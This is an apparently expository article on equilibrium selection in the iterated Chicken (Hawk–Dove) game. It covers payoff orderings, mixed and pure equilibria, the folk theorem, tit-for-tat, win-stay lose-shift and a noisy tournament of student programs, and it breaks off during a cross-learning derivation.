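# Equilibrium selection in the iterated Chicken game: why cooperation and defection can both be stable for learning agents

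## The game of Chicken and the problem of choosing between its equilibria

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest between two drivers who speed toward each other down a narrow road. If only one swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and loses face, and the other wins. If neither swerves, they crash. Biologists study the same game as Hawk–Dove, in which two animals can fight over a resource or back off. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to Chicken. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) cites applications to bargaining, industrial disputes, contested territory and dividing tasks within a team.

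Game theorists usually begin by finding a game's Nash equilibria, the pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has several, and they favour different players, so the concept alone doesn't determine who should yield. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium players will reach, and why. It gets harder when the same two players meet repeatedly and learn from their earlier payoffs. One may end up always yielding to the other, or they may both yield, take turns, or keep crashing. All of these patterns depend on the payoffs of a single round.

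### The payoffs

Each player has two actions: Swerve, which counts as cooperating, and Straight, which counts as defecting. Four letters stand for what a player can get. T (temptation) is the payoff for going Straight against a player who swerves, R (reward) the payoff when both swerve, S (sucker) the payoff for swerving against a player who goes Straight, and P (punishment) the payoff in a crash. A game is Chicken when T > R > S > P. A convenient set of numbers in that order is 1, 0, −2 and −4, and the calculations below use it unless another set appears beside them. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

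| | Column: Swerve | Column: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Swerve** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Row: Straight** | 1, −2 | −4, −4 |

With these payoffs, the winner gets 1 more than from mutual swerving and the loser gets 2 less, so their combined payoff is −1, compared with 0 for mutual swerving and −8 for a crash. Two players who took turns winning would average −1/2 each, which is worse for both than swerving every time.

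In another version of Chicken, described by Arigapudi and his co-authors, a buyer and a seller haggle over a house. Two soft bargainers get 1 each. A hard bargainer facing a soft one gets 1 + g and leaves the other 1 − g, where g is a number between 0 and 1. Two hard bargainers get 0, because the deal will probably fall through. The payoffs add up to 2 whether one or both players are soft, so the only advantage of both being soft is that they get equal shares. Both this game and the previous one have the order T > R > S > P, but they differ in how much the players jointly lose when one of them always wins.

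### The equilibria of a single round

Finding the equilibria in which nobody randomises takes four checks, one per cell.

If Row and Column both swerve, each gets 0 but could get 1 by going Straight alone. Mutual swerving is therefore not an equilibrium of the single round, although it gives the best total. If both go Straight, each gets −4 but could get −2 by swerving alone, so a crash is not an equilibrium either.

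When Row goes Straight and Column swerves, Row gets 1 and Column gets −2. Row would get 0 by switching to Swerve, and Column would get −4 by switching to Straight. Neither player gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for Column to go Straight and Row to swerve. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

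There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let q be the probability that Column swerves. Row's expected payoffs are then

- for Swerve: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−2) = −2 + 2q
- for Straight: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−4) = −4 + 5q

The two are equal when q = 2/3. If Column swerves more often than that, Row does better to go Straight, and if Column swerves less often, Row does better to swerve. Only at exactly 2/3 is Row willing to randomise at all. The game looks the same from Column's side, so the pair in which each player swerves with probability 2/3 is an equilibrium, the mixed equilibrium. For any Chicken payoffs the probability of swerving is

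(S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R)).

A player gains S − P (here 2) by swerving instead of going Straight when the opponent goes Straight, and T − R (here 1) by going Straight instead of swerving when the opponent swerves.

In the mixed equilibrium, both players swerve in 4/9 of cases, exactly one swerves in another 4/9, and they crash in 1/9. Each player's expected payoff is −2/3.

In this equilibrium, each player swerves with the probability that leaves the other player indifferent between swerving and going straight. This probability is not chosen to improve the player's own payoff. A worse crash therefore makes both players better off, because both swerve more often. If P changes from −4 to −10, each player swerves with probability 8/9, they crash once in 81 rounds on average, and each player's expected payoff rises from −2/3 to −2/9.

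The players also have little reason to stay at the mixed equilibrium. At q = 2/3, Row gets −2/3 from either action, so Row loses nothing by changing how often it swerves. If Column starts to swerve slightly more often, say 70% of the time, Straight pays Row −0.5 and Swerve pays −0.6. Row should then go Straight every time, and Column should respond by swerving every time, which is one of the strict equilibria. Whether learning players actually move this way depends on how they learn.

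### How Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of what people know about cooperation in repeated games comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Silence is cooperation, confession is defection, and the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S.

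The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from Chicken only in the order of the last two letters. Exchanging the −2 and the −4 in the matrix above turns it into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where swerving against Straight gives −4 and mutual Straight gives −2. Straight is now better both against a player who swerves (1 against 0) and against a player who goes Straight (−2 against −4). An action that is better whatever the other player does is called dominant, and a player who has one doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Here both players have one, so the round has a single equilibrium, mutual Straight, even though both would prefer the outcome they get by cooperating.

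In Chicken, the best reply to Swerve is Straight and the best reply to Straight is Swerve. Neither action is dominant, so a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. The game has two equilibria in which the players never crash, but each player prefers a different one. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this selection problem because it has only one equilibrium, though that equilibrium is bad for both players.

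It also changes how the other player responds to defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a robber who learns that the other will certainly confess has a further reason to confess. In Chicken, a driver who learns that the other will certainly go Straight has a reason to swerve. A reputation for defecting therefore encourages the other player to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but to yield in Chicken. The familiar advice about punishing defectors needs care in Chicken, because a player who punishes by going Straight will crash if the other player also goes Straight.

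### Why the usual criteria do not choose

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to select a single equilibrium as the solution for each noncooperative game, meaning a game in which players cannot make binding agreements. They compared equilibria mainly by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. It risk-dominates another if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do.

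The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives a version in which each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates because it pays both hunters more.

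In a game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. At the stag equilibrium, a deviator drops from 4 to 3, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. At the hare equilibrium, a deviator drops from 2 to 0, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, and a hunter should go for the stag only if at least two-thirds confident that the other will. Where risk dominance and payoff dominance conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave precedence to payoff dominance, but van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing.

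The conflict does not arise in Chicken, because neither criterion ranks the two pure equilibria. Row gets 1 in one and −2 in the other, and Column the reverse, so neither equilibrium pays both players more. At the equilibrium that favours Row, Row would lose 1 by deviating and Column would lose 2. At the one that favours Column, Row would lose 2 and Column 1. Risk dominance compares the products of these losses, which are both 2. The products are equal for any Chicken payoffs, since each is (T − R) × (S − P). Harsanyi and Selten built this tie into their axioms for risk dominance: when a game is symmetric and the players prefer opposite equilibria, neither equilibrium risk-dominates.

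Van Damme also describes risk dominance geometrically, using a square whose sides are Row's and Column's probabilities of swerving. Each equilibrium has a region of the square where its actions are the best replies for both players, and the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger region. In Chicken, each pure equilibrium's region covers 2/9 of the square. In another 4/9, each player swerves so rarely that the other's best reply is to swerve. In the remaining 1/9, each swerves so often that the other's best reply is to go Straight, and they would crash if both did so.

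Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not determine who yields either. Arigapudi's group point out that all three equilibria pass the standard refinements, such as perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the players. Van Damme discusses a less standard refinement, persistence, which requires an equilibrium to hold up when the players' beliefs shift slightly. Persistence eliminates the mixed equilibrium in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different meeting places. The same reasoning, illustrated by the 70% example, eliminates it in Chicken, but both pure equilibria survive.

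### Treating symmetric players alike

Harsanyi and Selten wanted their theory to recommend a unique solution for every game, based only on the game's mathematical structure and regardless of the circumstances in which people play it. In Chicken, these requirements lead to the mixed equilibrium. If the theory recommended that Row go Straight and Column swerve, exchanging the players' names would leave the matrix unchanged, so the recommendation would also have to stay the same. But it would now assign Straight to the player who had just been told to swerve. Since the theory can recommend only one solution, the solution of a symmetric game must be symmetric, and the mixed equilibrium is the only symmetric equilibrium of Chicken.

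The mixed equilibrium is a consistent answer, but it gives each player an expected payoff of only −2/3. If the players could let a coin toss that both of them see decide which pure equilibrium to play, each would expect half of 1 plus half of −2, or −1/2. This is just as fair and better for both, since it removes the crashes. Shared signals of this kind lead to the idea of correlated equilibrium. Mutual swerving, at 0 each, would be better still, but it is not an equilibrium of the round. The mixed equilibrium has the same defect in the house sale, where each side plays hard with probability g, so with g = 1/2 a quarter of all negotiations end in a clash between two hard bargainers.

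Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give the best case for this recommendation that does not rest on Harsanyi and Selten's postulates. They argue that players who cannot tell options apart do well to choose a strategy that does not depend on telling them apart. In their first example, two players must name the same colour without communicating. A match on yellow, blue or green gives each player 12, a match on red gives each 10, and a mismatch gives them nothing. Nothing distinguishes the three better colours, so players who aim for 12 can only guess, which gives them an expected payoff of 4. They should therefore both say red.

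No pair of matching actions is an equilibrium in Chicken, so a pure equilibrium requires the players to act differently, and they can go wrong by relying on a distinction between them that does not exist. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, the payoffs are T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each player swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1 (the paper prints 0.1, without the minus sign). If each player instead looks for a pure equilibrium, each may well choose the one it prefers, in which case both go Straight and get −10. Accepting an expected −0.1 looks like a reasonable way to reduce that risk. Sometimes the players also cannot avoid playing symmetrically. Two self-driving cars that run the same software will choose with the same probabilities if nothing in their inputs distinguishes them.

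The case is weaker, though, when something about the situation distinguishes the players. Van Damme contrasts Harsanyi and Selten's approach with one in which context can determine the equilibrium, and his example can be adapted to Chicken. Suppose that before the round Row may take a sure 0.5 instead of playing. Row declines, and Column sees this. Swerving would give Row at most 0, so Row cannot sensibly be planning to swerve. Column should conclude that Row will go Straight, and should swerve. If Column has the option instead, the roles reverse. Harsanyi and Selten's postulates exclude this reasoning. Under them, the round is worth −2/3 to Row regardless of what came before, so Row should have taken the 0.5, and Column can only interpret the refusal as a mistake.

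Van Damme treats the two approaches as incompatible but each coherent, and leaves readers to decide for themselves. The symmetric answer is hard to improve on for two indistinguishable strangers who will meet only once, but it seems inadequate for players who meet repeatedly. After one round in which Row went Straight and Column swerved, the players are no longer interchangeable, because their past moves distinguish them. A history-independent theory discards this kind of context.

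### What "defection is stable" can mean

In 1950, John Nash had already suggested a different way to think about equilibria, in which players need no theory of rational play because short-sighted players learn over many repetitions. On this view, equilibrium selection concerns where the learning process starts, where it stops, and whether a small disturbance would set it moving again. "Stable" can then mean several things, and it helps to distinguish them in Chicken because the claim that defection is stable can describe very different situations.

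A 50% defection rate can describe fixed roles, where one player always goes Straight and the other always swerves. They never crash, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Each round, the player who goes Straight gets 1 and the player who swerves gets −2. This is a failure of cooperation only in the sense that the payoffs are unequal and the pair together earns one unit less per round than if both swerved.

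Cooperation and defection can also persist together in mixed play, where a third of the moves are Straight. Either each player randomises or, in a large population, a third of the members always go Straight and the rest always swerve. Players do equally well on average, and one encounter in nine ends in a crash. Whether the mixture survives disturbances depends on how the population changes over time, a question covered by evolutionary game theory.

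Or it can mean that both players keep going Straight and keep crashing. This needs a different explanation from the other two because it is not an equilibrium of the round. Each player gets −4 and could get −2 by swerving. If it lasts, the way the players learn must keep them from discovering that gain or acting on it. They are then at a rest point, a state that a learning process does not leave once it gets there. A rest point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Arigapudi and colleagues found a milder case in a model where newcomers to a population choose an action after seeing only a handful of past encounters. The population can settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium of the game, with hawks often clashing with hawks.

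Lasting cooperation needs the same kind of explanation. When both players swerve, each passes up a gain of 1 every round. A player might do this because of how the other would respond, or because its learning rule does not lead it to pursue the extra gain.

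## What becomes stable when the game is repeated

In a single round of Chicken, a player who expects the other to swerve does best to go Straight. Repetition can change that, because the other player can respond in later rounds. A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history of play, so a player's moves can depend on how the other has behaved.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, so it determines how much a later response matters. It can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. A payoff of x in every round has a discounted total of x/(1 − δ). Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − δ gives an average per round, which is easier to compare with the matrix. The averages below are calculated this way unless otherwise stated.

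### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. In the version that Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, take as their starting point, a pair of average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium if

- some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it,
- each player gets more than their minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them, and
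- the game has no final round and both players have a δ close enough to 1.

The players must also be able to observe each other's past behaviour. In the proof, both players follow the pattern that produces the desired payoffs until one departs from it, and the other then holds the deviator to the minimax value for ever. If the players are patient enough, no gain from a single round outweighs the loss from this punishment.

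To find the minimax value in Chicken, suppose Column tries to minimize Row's payoff and swerves with probability q. Row can choose the better of −2 + 2q (from swerving) and −4 + 5q (from going Straight). Both payoffs fall as q falls, so Column minimizes Row's payoff by never swerving, and Row's best reply is then to yield every time for −2. The minimax value is therefore S, the payoff from yielding, rather than P, because a player can always avoid a crash by swerving.

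Exchanging the −2 and the −4 turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same minimax value of −2. In that Prisoner's Dilemma, the punisher also gets −2, since both players end up defecting. In Chicken, the punisher gets 1 if the other player gives in; otherwise both get −4.

The theorem therefore covers every feasible pair of payoffs in which both players get more than −2. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (−2, −2). The region includes mutual swerving and turn-taking, but also some very poor arrangements. For example, two patient players could be in equilibrium while crashing in every third round and swerving in the others, for an average of about −1.33 each. The theorem establishes which patterns are possible in equilibrium, but repetition makes the selection problem worse, because a single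 round has three equilibria and the repeated game has infinitely many.

It also leaves open whether the players would carry out their threats. In a Nash equilibrium, a threat can deter both players from deviating even if the punisher would regret acting on it, because nobody deviates and the threat is never carried out. Subgame perfection excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those the players never expected to reach. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games the folk theorem still holds under this stricter requirement. In their construction, both players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, which in Chicken means deliberately crashing, and then return to the original pattern.

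### Fixed roles and turn-taking

Two patterns are stable without threats. In one, Row always goes Straight and Column always swerves, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each player's move is the best reply to the other's in every round, so deviating lowers a player's payoff in that round. It also brings no later gain, because the other player's future moves don't depend on it. Fixed roles are therefore an equilibrium at any δ, even 0.

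Biologists see this pattern among animals that live in groups. In *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018) define a dominance relation as one animal persistently playing Hawk while the other persistently plays Dove. Animals in a new group often fight a lot at first, then live peacefully for long periods, with the subordinates giving way. In the model, animals differ in fighting ability and learn from early fights who is stronger, which gives them a reason to settle on one assignment of roles. Players in the symmetric matrix have no such reason, but their roles would be just as stable once formed.

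The yielding player averages −2, which is the minimax value, and no equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less. The equilibrium in which Row always wins is therefore as bad for Column as the worst punishment Row could impose.

Turn-taking is stable for the same reason. If Row goes Straight in odd rounds and Column in even rounds, each round is one of the pure equilibria. A player who goes Straight out of turn gets −4 instead of −2. The players must still settle who goes first, which matters more the less patient they are. The player who goes Straight first averages (1 − 2δ)/(1 + δ) and the other averages (−2 + δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 these are −0.42 and −0.58, and both approach −0.5 as δ approaches 1.

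### Mutual swerving needs a threat

Swerving in every round gives both players 0, which is more than either gets from taking turns if δ is above 1/2. But each could get 1 in a round by going Straight while the other swerves, so mutual swerving is stable only if something deters them from doing so.

The harshest possible threat is that a player who goes Straight must yield in every later round. Loyal play gives an average of R. A deviator gets T once and S ever after, an average of (1 − δ)T + δS. Loyalty is at least as good when

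δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 1/3.

S is also the minimax value, so no threat can hold a player to a lower payoff. If δ is below 1/3, no equilibrium of any kind has both players swerving in every round.

This threat has an advantage over the mutual crashing in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof because it puts the players in fixed roles that neither wants to leave. The wronged player earns 1 per round while carrying out the punishment, and the deviator would only do worse by resisting. Fudenberg and Maskin credit Abreu with the general principle that players can punish a deviator by switching to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. In many games that equilibrium is complicated to construct, but in Chicken it repeats an equilibrium of the single round.

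The weak point is that both players must agree on what a deviation means. Row, having gone Straight and won, is supposed to conclude that it must yield from then on. Row might instead conclude that Column tends to yield. If each then expects the other to yield, both go Straight, so the problem of who yields recurs in the punishment. The formal argument excludes this disagreement by assumption, because an equilibrium includes correct expectations about play after a deviation.

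The players could instead use a punishment that treats them alike. In an older result by Friedman, which Fudenberg and Maskin restate, players respond to any deviation by playing an equilibrium of the single round for ever. This can sustain any pattern of play that both prefer to that equilibrium. For mutual swerving, which pays each player 0, the punishment must be the mixed equilibrium, which pays each −2/3, because one player gets 1 in either pure equilibrium and would prefer it to mutual swerving. A deviator then averages (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × (−2/3), which is no better than 0 when δ ≥ 0.6. So the players need to be considerably more patient than if they could agree in advance that the deviator is the one who yields.

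The crash payoff P does not affect the 1/3 threshold, because a deviator who accepts the punishment never crashes. If players instead fall back on the mixed equilibrium, a worse crash makes cooperation harder to sustain. When P falls from −4 to −10, the mixed equilibrium's expected payoff rises from −2/3 to −2/9, so the punishment is milder and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 9/11, or about 0.82.

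A known final round matters less in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so the last round can't reward cooperation in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* covers this as the Chainstore Paradox. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoit and Krishna, and by Friedman, in which results like the folk theorem can hold even with a fixed end if the single round has several equilibria, as it does in Chicken.

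For example, suppose that two players who don't discount future payoffs will meet exactly ten times. Both swerve for eight rounds, then Row wins the ninth and Column the tenth. Anyone who goes Straight during the first eight rounds must yield in all the remaining rounds. A player who deviates in round 8 gains 1 in that round but then gets a total of −4 from the last two rounds instead of −1. Deviating earlier is even worse. In each of the last two rounds, the players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so neither gains by deviating.

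### Tit-for-tat and the problem of retaliation

Much of the literature on repeated games concerns tit-for-tat, a milder rule than punishing a single lapse forever. A player using it swerves in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat, and Row goes Straight once before returning to Swerve. Row gets 1 in that round and −2 in the next, when Column copies the move. After that both swerve again. Row's net gain from this deviation is 1 − 2δ, so Row does not benefit when δ ≥ 1/2. The same threshold applies if Row repeats the deviation. Going Straight for good leads to a crash in every later round, so Row does not benefit from it when δ ≥ 1/5. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2.

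When δ is above 1/2, Row is deterred only by the threat of a retaliation that Column would rather not carry out. Under tit-for-tat, Column goes Straight in the round after Row's defection, and Row swerves. Each then keeps copying the other's last move, so they trade places indefinitely, and Column's average payoff from the retaliation onward is (1 − 2δ)/(1 + δ). If Column swerved instead of retaliating, both would return to mutual swerving, with an average of 0. Retaliation is therefore better for Column only when δ is below 1/2, and in that range it is too weak to deter Row. At δ = 0.9, retaliating lowers Column's average payoff by 0.42 per round.

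At exactly δ = 1/2, Column is indifferent, but tit-for-tat still fails subgame perfection after a crash, when both players copy Straight and keep crashing for −4 per round. Either could swerve once and turn the crashes into alternation, which averages −1 at δ = 1/2. Swerving is also better at every other δ, so a pair of tit-for-tat players in Chicken is never subgame-perfect.

Column's case for forgiving assumes that Row also plays tit-for-tat and defected by mistake. If Row is instead testing how much Column will tolerate, forgiving encourages another defection, and a player who always forgives will always swerve. Column needs a way to retaliate without provoking counter-retaliation.

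Contrite tit-for-tat, which researchers originally proposed to cope with mistakes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, makes retaliation credible. A player who defects without provocation accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. In Chicken, the defector gets 1, then yields once for −2, and then both swerve. This deters defection when δ is at least 1/2, as ordinary tit-for-tat does, but here Column wants to retaliate, because Column gets 1 by retaliating and 0 by forgiving. The defector has no reason to resist, because resisting would cause a crash and the defector would still have to yield afterwards. Requiring two rounds of yielding would lower the threshold to about 0.37, and longer punishments bring it down toward 1/3.

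### Win-stay, lose-shift and mistakes

A player who uses win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (S or P). Two such players both swerve after a round in which they chose the same action, and both go Straight after a round in which they chose differently.

Suppose both players have been swerving and Row switches to Straight. Row wins and stays with Straight, while Column loses and shifts to Straight, so they crash in the next round. Both have now lost, so both shift back to Swerve. This is a one-round version of Fudenberg and Maskin's punishment by mutual crashing, though neither player needs to think of it as punishment.

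Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects and then crashes once gets 1 − 4δ, so defecting gains nothing when δ ≥ 1/4. But the players must also be willing to go through with the crash. Going Straight as the rule prescribes gives −4 now and 0 afterwards. Swerving at the last moment gives −2 now, but it leaves the two players with different actions, so they crash one round later and the total is −2 − 4δ. Going through with the crash is therefore better when δ ≥ 1/2, or, for any Chicken payoffs, when δ ≥ (S − P)/(R − P). So win-stay, lose-shift makes mutual swerving subgame-perfect at δ ≥ 1/2, while tit-for-tat can't do so at any δ. A more damaging crash raises this threshold. With P = −10, the players need δ ≥ 0.8 before they will accept the crash that restores cooperation.

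The two rules also differ in how they recover from accidents. Suppose both players have been swerving and Row goes Straight by mistake in round 2:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat: Row** | Swerve | Straight (mistake) | Swerve | Straight | Swerve |
| **Tit-for-tat: Column** | Swerve | Swerve | Straight | Swerve | Straight |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift: Row** | Swerve | Straight (mistake) | Straight | Swerve | Swerve |
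| **Win-stay, lose-shift: Column** | Swerve | Swerve | Straight | Swerve | Swerve |

The tit-for-tat players alternate until another mistake happens. That mistake may return them to mutual swerving or leave both going Straight, in which case they crash every round until the next mistake. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, they spend a quarter of their time swerving together, half of it alternating and a quarter of it crashing. In the long run each gets −1.25 per round, almost twice as bad as the mixed equilibrium. Making mistakes rarer does not help, because the players then also wait longer for a mistake that undoes the damage of earlier ones. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover in two rounds. They lose about 0.09 per round if 1% of moves go wrong and 0.71 if 10% do.

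*Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* (Au, Kraus and Nau, 2007) reports a tournament with mistakes of this kind. Each of the 37 students in an AI class wrote a program, and the programs played 300-round games in which every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, S = 3 and P = 0. Both programs chose to swerve in 38% of rounds, exactly one did in about 60%, and both chose Straight in 2%.

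The 60% reflects mostly fixed roles, not turn-taking. When exactly one program chose Straight, the same program alone did so again in the next round about 85% of the time, and the two traded places less than 1% of the time. Programs that had just yielded to a defector went Straight in the next round only about 3% of the time, so there was very little tit-for-tat. The highest-scoring programs went Straight often, whatever the other program did.

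Each program averaged about 3.7 points per round. Two tit-for-tat players with the same mistakes would settle at 3, because a quarter of their rounds would be crashes worth 0 points. How common each pattern was depends on what this one class happened to write, but strict retaliation has poor prospects whatever the class wrote. Carlsson's thesis *Conflicts in Information Ecosystems* reports similar results from simulations, in which games like Chicken favoured more complex and generous strategies, while tit-for-tat was often the most successful in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. A generous variant of tit-for-tat, for instance, answers some defections with Swerve, so the players can stop alternating or crashing without waiting for a second mistake.

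Au and colleagues also tested a filter that lets a program ignore a move that breaks the other program's established pattern. About 71% of the filter's corrections were right, and average scores rose slightly. But play became less cooperative when one of the two programs had the filter. Mutual swerving fell from 38% to 33% of rounds, and the share of rounds in which only the filtered program went Straight rose from 30% to 36%.

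### Why permanent crashing is not an equilibrium

Crashes can occur in equilibrium, as the punishment in win-stay, lose-shift shows, but they cannot go on forever. Suppose that two players' strategies lead them to go Straight in every round, so that each averages −4. If Row swerved every time instead, it would get either −2 or 0 in each round, whatever Column did, and so would average at least −2. Row gains by changing alone, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

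This argument holds for any δ and any threat by Column, because Row can always yield and doing so never gives a payoff below −2. The corresponding argument fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player facing a constant defector does worse by cooperating than by defecting. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium there, and it is the usual picture of cooperation breaking down. Anyone who applies that picture to Chicken will misread a pair that keeps crashing, because at least one of the players could improve its payoff without any cooperation from the other.

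The same reasoning limits how often the players can crash in equilibrium. Each player must average at least −2, so their combined average must be at least −4. Their combined payoff is −8 in a crash and at most 0 in any other outcome. Crashes can therefore make up at most half of all rounds, with later rounds weighted less according to δ.

The lower bound of −2 also limits how long a run of crashes can last. After n crashes, the best the players can do together is swerve forever, which gives each an average payoff of −4(1 − δⁿ). This is at least −2 only if δⁿ ≥ 1/2, so at δ = 0.9 an equilibrium can begin with six certain crashes but not seven. Six are possible if each player expects that whoever swerves early will have to yield forever. This equilibrium is wasteful, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect the players to avoid it.

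### When taking turns is better than swerving together

Mutual swerving gives the pair the highest total with the payoffs used so far, but not in every game of Chicken. The two players' payoffs add up to T + S when one goes Straight and the other swerves, and to 2R when both swerve. If 2R < T + S, players who take turns going Straight do better over time than players who always swerve.

If T rises from 1 to 3 while the other payoffs stay at R = 0, S = −2 and P = −4, the game is still Chicken because T > R > S > P still holds. But two players who take turns going Straight now average (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 each when δ is close to 1, while mutual swerving still gives them 0. Going Straight half the time is therefore no longer a failure of cooperation, and a pair that swerved in every round would earn less than it could by alternating.

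When players take turns, the one who yields first averages (−2 + 3δ)/(1 + δ). This is above 0, the payoff from mutual swerving, only when δ > 2/3, so a less patient player would prefer that both always swerve. Permanent mutual swerving is also still an equilibrium when δ ≥ 3/5, by the same formula as before. Patient players can therefore get stuck in a pattern that looks fully cooperative, even though both would do better by taking turns.

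In this game, tit-for-tat cannot sustain mutual swerving however patient the players are, because a single defection against it now gains 3 − 2δ, which is positive at any δ. Retaliation, which was hard to justify earlier, becomes attractive because it leads to the alternation the players want. One of the four strategies in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (2019) is suspicious tit-for-tat, a variant that opens by defecting (Snowdrift is another name for Chicken). Paired with ordinary tit-for-tat, it alternates from the first round without either player making a mistake.

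Lipman (1986), in *Cooperation among egoists in Prisoners' Dilemma and Chicken games*, applied Robert Axelrod's evolutionary approach to a game that includes both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken as special cases. He found that the main barrier to the evolution of cooperation in Chicken is that cooperating may not be socially optimal, and that strong forces nevertheless push players toward the social optimum. A low rate of swerving is therefore hard to interpret without the payoffs. In the tournament that Au and colleagues ran, T + S and 2R were both 8, so the fixed roles that filled so many rounds gave the pair the same total as mutual swerving, but divided it unequally. T + S also equals 2R in the house sale.

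Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives the same condition on a scale where a crash has a payoff of 0 and mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1. The payoff for yielding is then u and the payoff for winning is 1 + v. Mutual cooperation is best if u + v < 1, and alternation is best if u + v > 1. The original matrix has u = 0.5 and v = 0.25, so u + v = 0.75 and mutual cooperation is best. Raising T to 3 increases u + v to 1.25, which makes alternation best.

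Nowak distinguishes two ways of sharing the wins when alternation is best. SWAP players trade roles after every round in which one of them yielded. HOLD players keep their roles after such a round, and choose at random after a crash or mutual swerving. Occasional mistakes lead to these random choices, so HOLD players reverse roles from time to time and earn as much as SWAP players over a very long game. Players who discount the future would not value the two strategies equally, because the loser under HOLD may wait a long time for the next reversal.

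In Nowak's simulations, players copied more successful members of a population and occasionally tried new strategies. Large populations whose members remembered only the last round reached full cooperation in Snowdrift games with u + v < 1, whatever strategies they started with. With u + v > 1, the populations settled on alternating who yields every round if R was greater than S. If u was above 1, they often ended up in what Nowak calls the "Hold-trap", in which inefficient versions of HOLD take over and SWAP cannot invade. But in those games a player would rather yield to a defector than have both cooperate, so S is greater than R and the game is not Chicken as defined here.

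## Why simple learners end up with one yielding and one not

Players who sustain mutual swerving with a threat have to anticipate how the other will respond. A naive learner instead repeats actions that have earned high payoffs and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this treatment is exact when the other player has stopped changing, but wrong when both are learning, because each is adapting to a situation that the other keeps changing.

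The learners considered here also ignore what happened in particular past rounds. Row swerves with probability x and Column with probability y, and each adjusts its own probability as payoffs come in.

### From rewards to an equation

Row's gain from swerving is its expected payoff from swerving minus its expected payoff from going straight, (−2 + 2y) − (−4 + 5y) = 2 − 3y, which is positive only while Column swerves less than two-thirds of the time. Likewise, Column's gain is 2 − 3x.

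Cross learning, one of the simplest learning rules, makes a player more likely to repeat its last action, in proportion to the reward. The rule needs rewards between 0 and 1, so we add 4 to every payoff and divide by 5. A crash is then worth 0, yielding 0.4, mutual swerving 0.8 and winning 1. With a reward r and a step size α, a player that has just swerved raises its probability x of swerving by αr(1 − x), and a player that has just gone Straight lowers it by αrx. If x = 0.5 and α = 0.1, yielding to a player who goes Straight raises x to 0.52, winning lowers it to 0.45, and a crash leaves it unchanged. Even yielding makes a player more likely to yield again, so whether x rises or falls on average depends on which action has the higher average reward.

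Let s be the average reward for swerving and d the average reward for going Straight. Row swerves with probability x and goes Straight with probability 1 − x, so the expected change in x is

x · αs(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αdx = αx(1 − x)(s − d).

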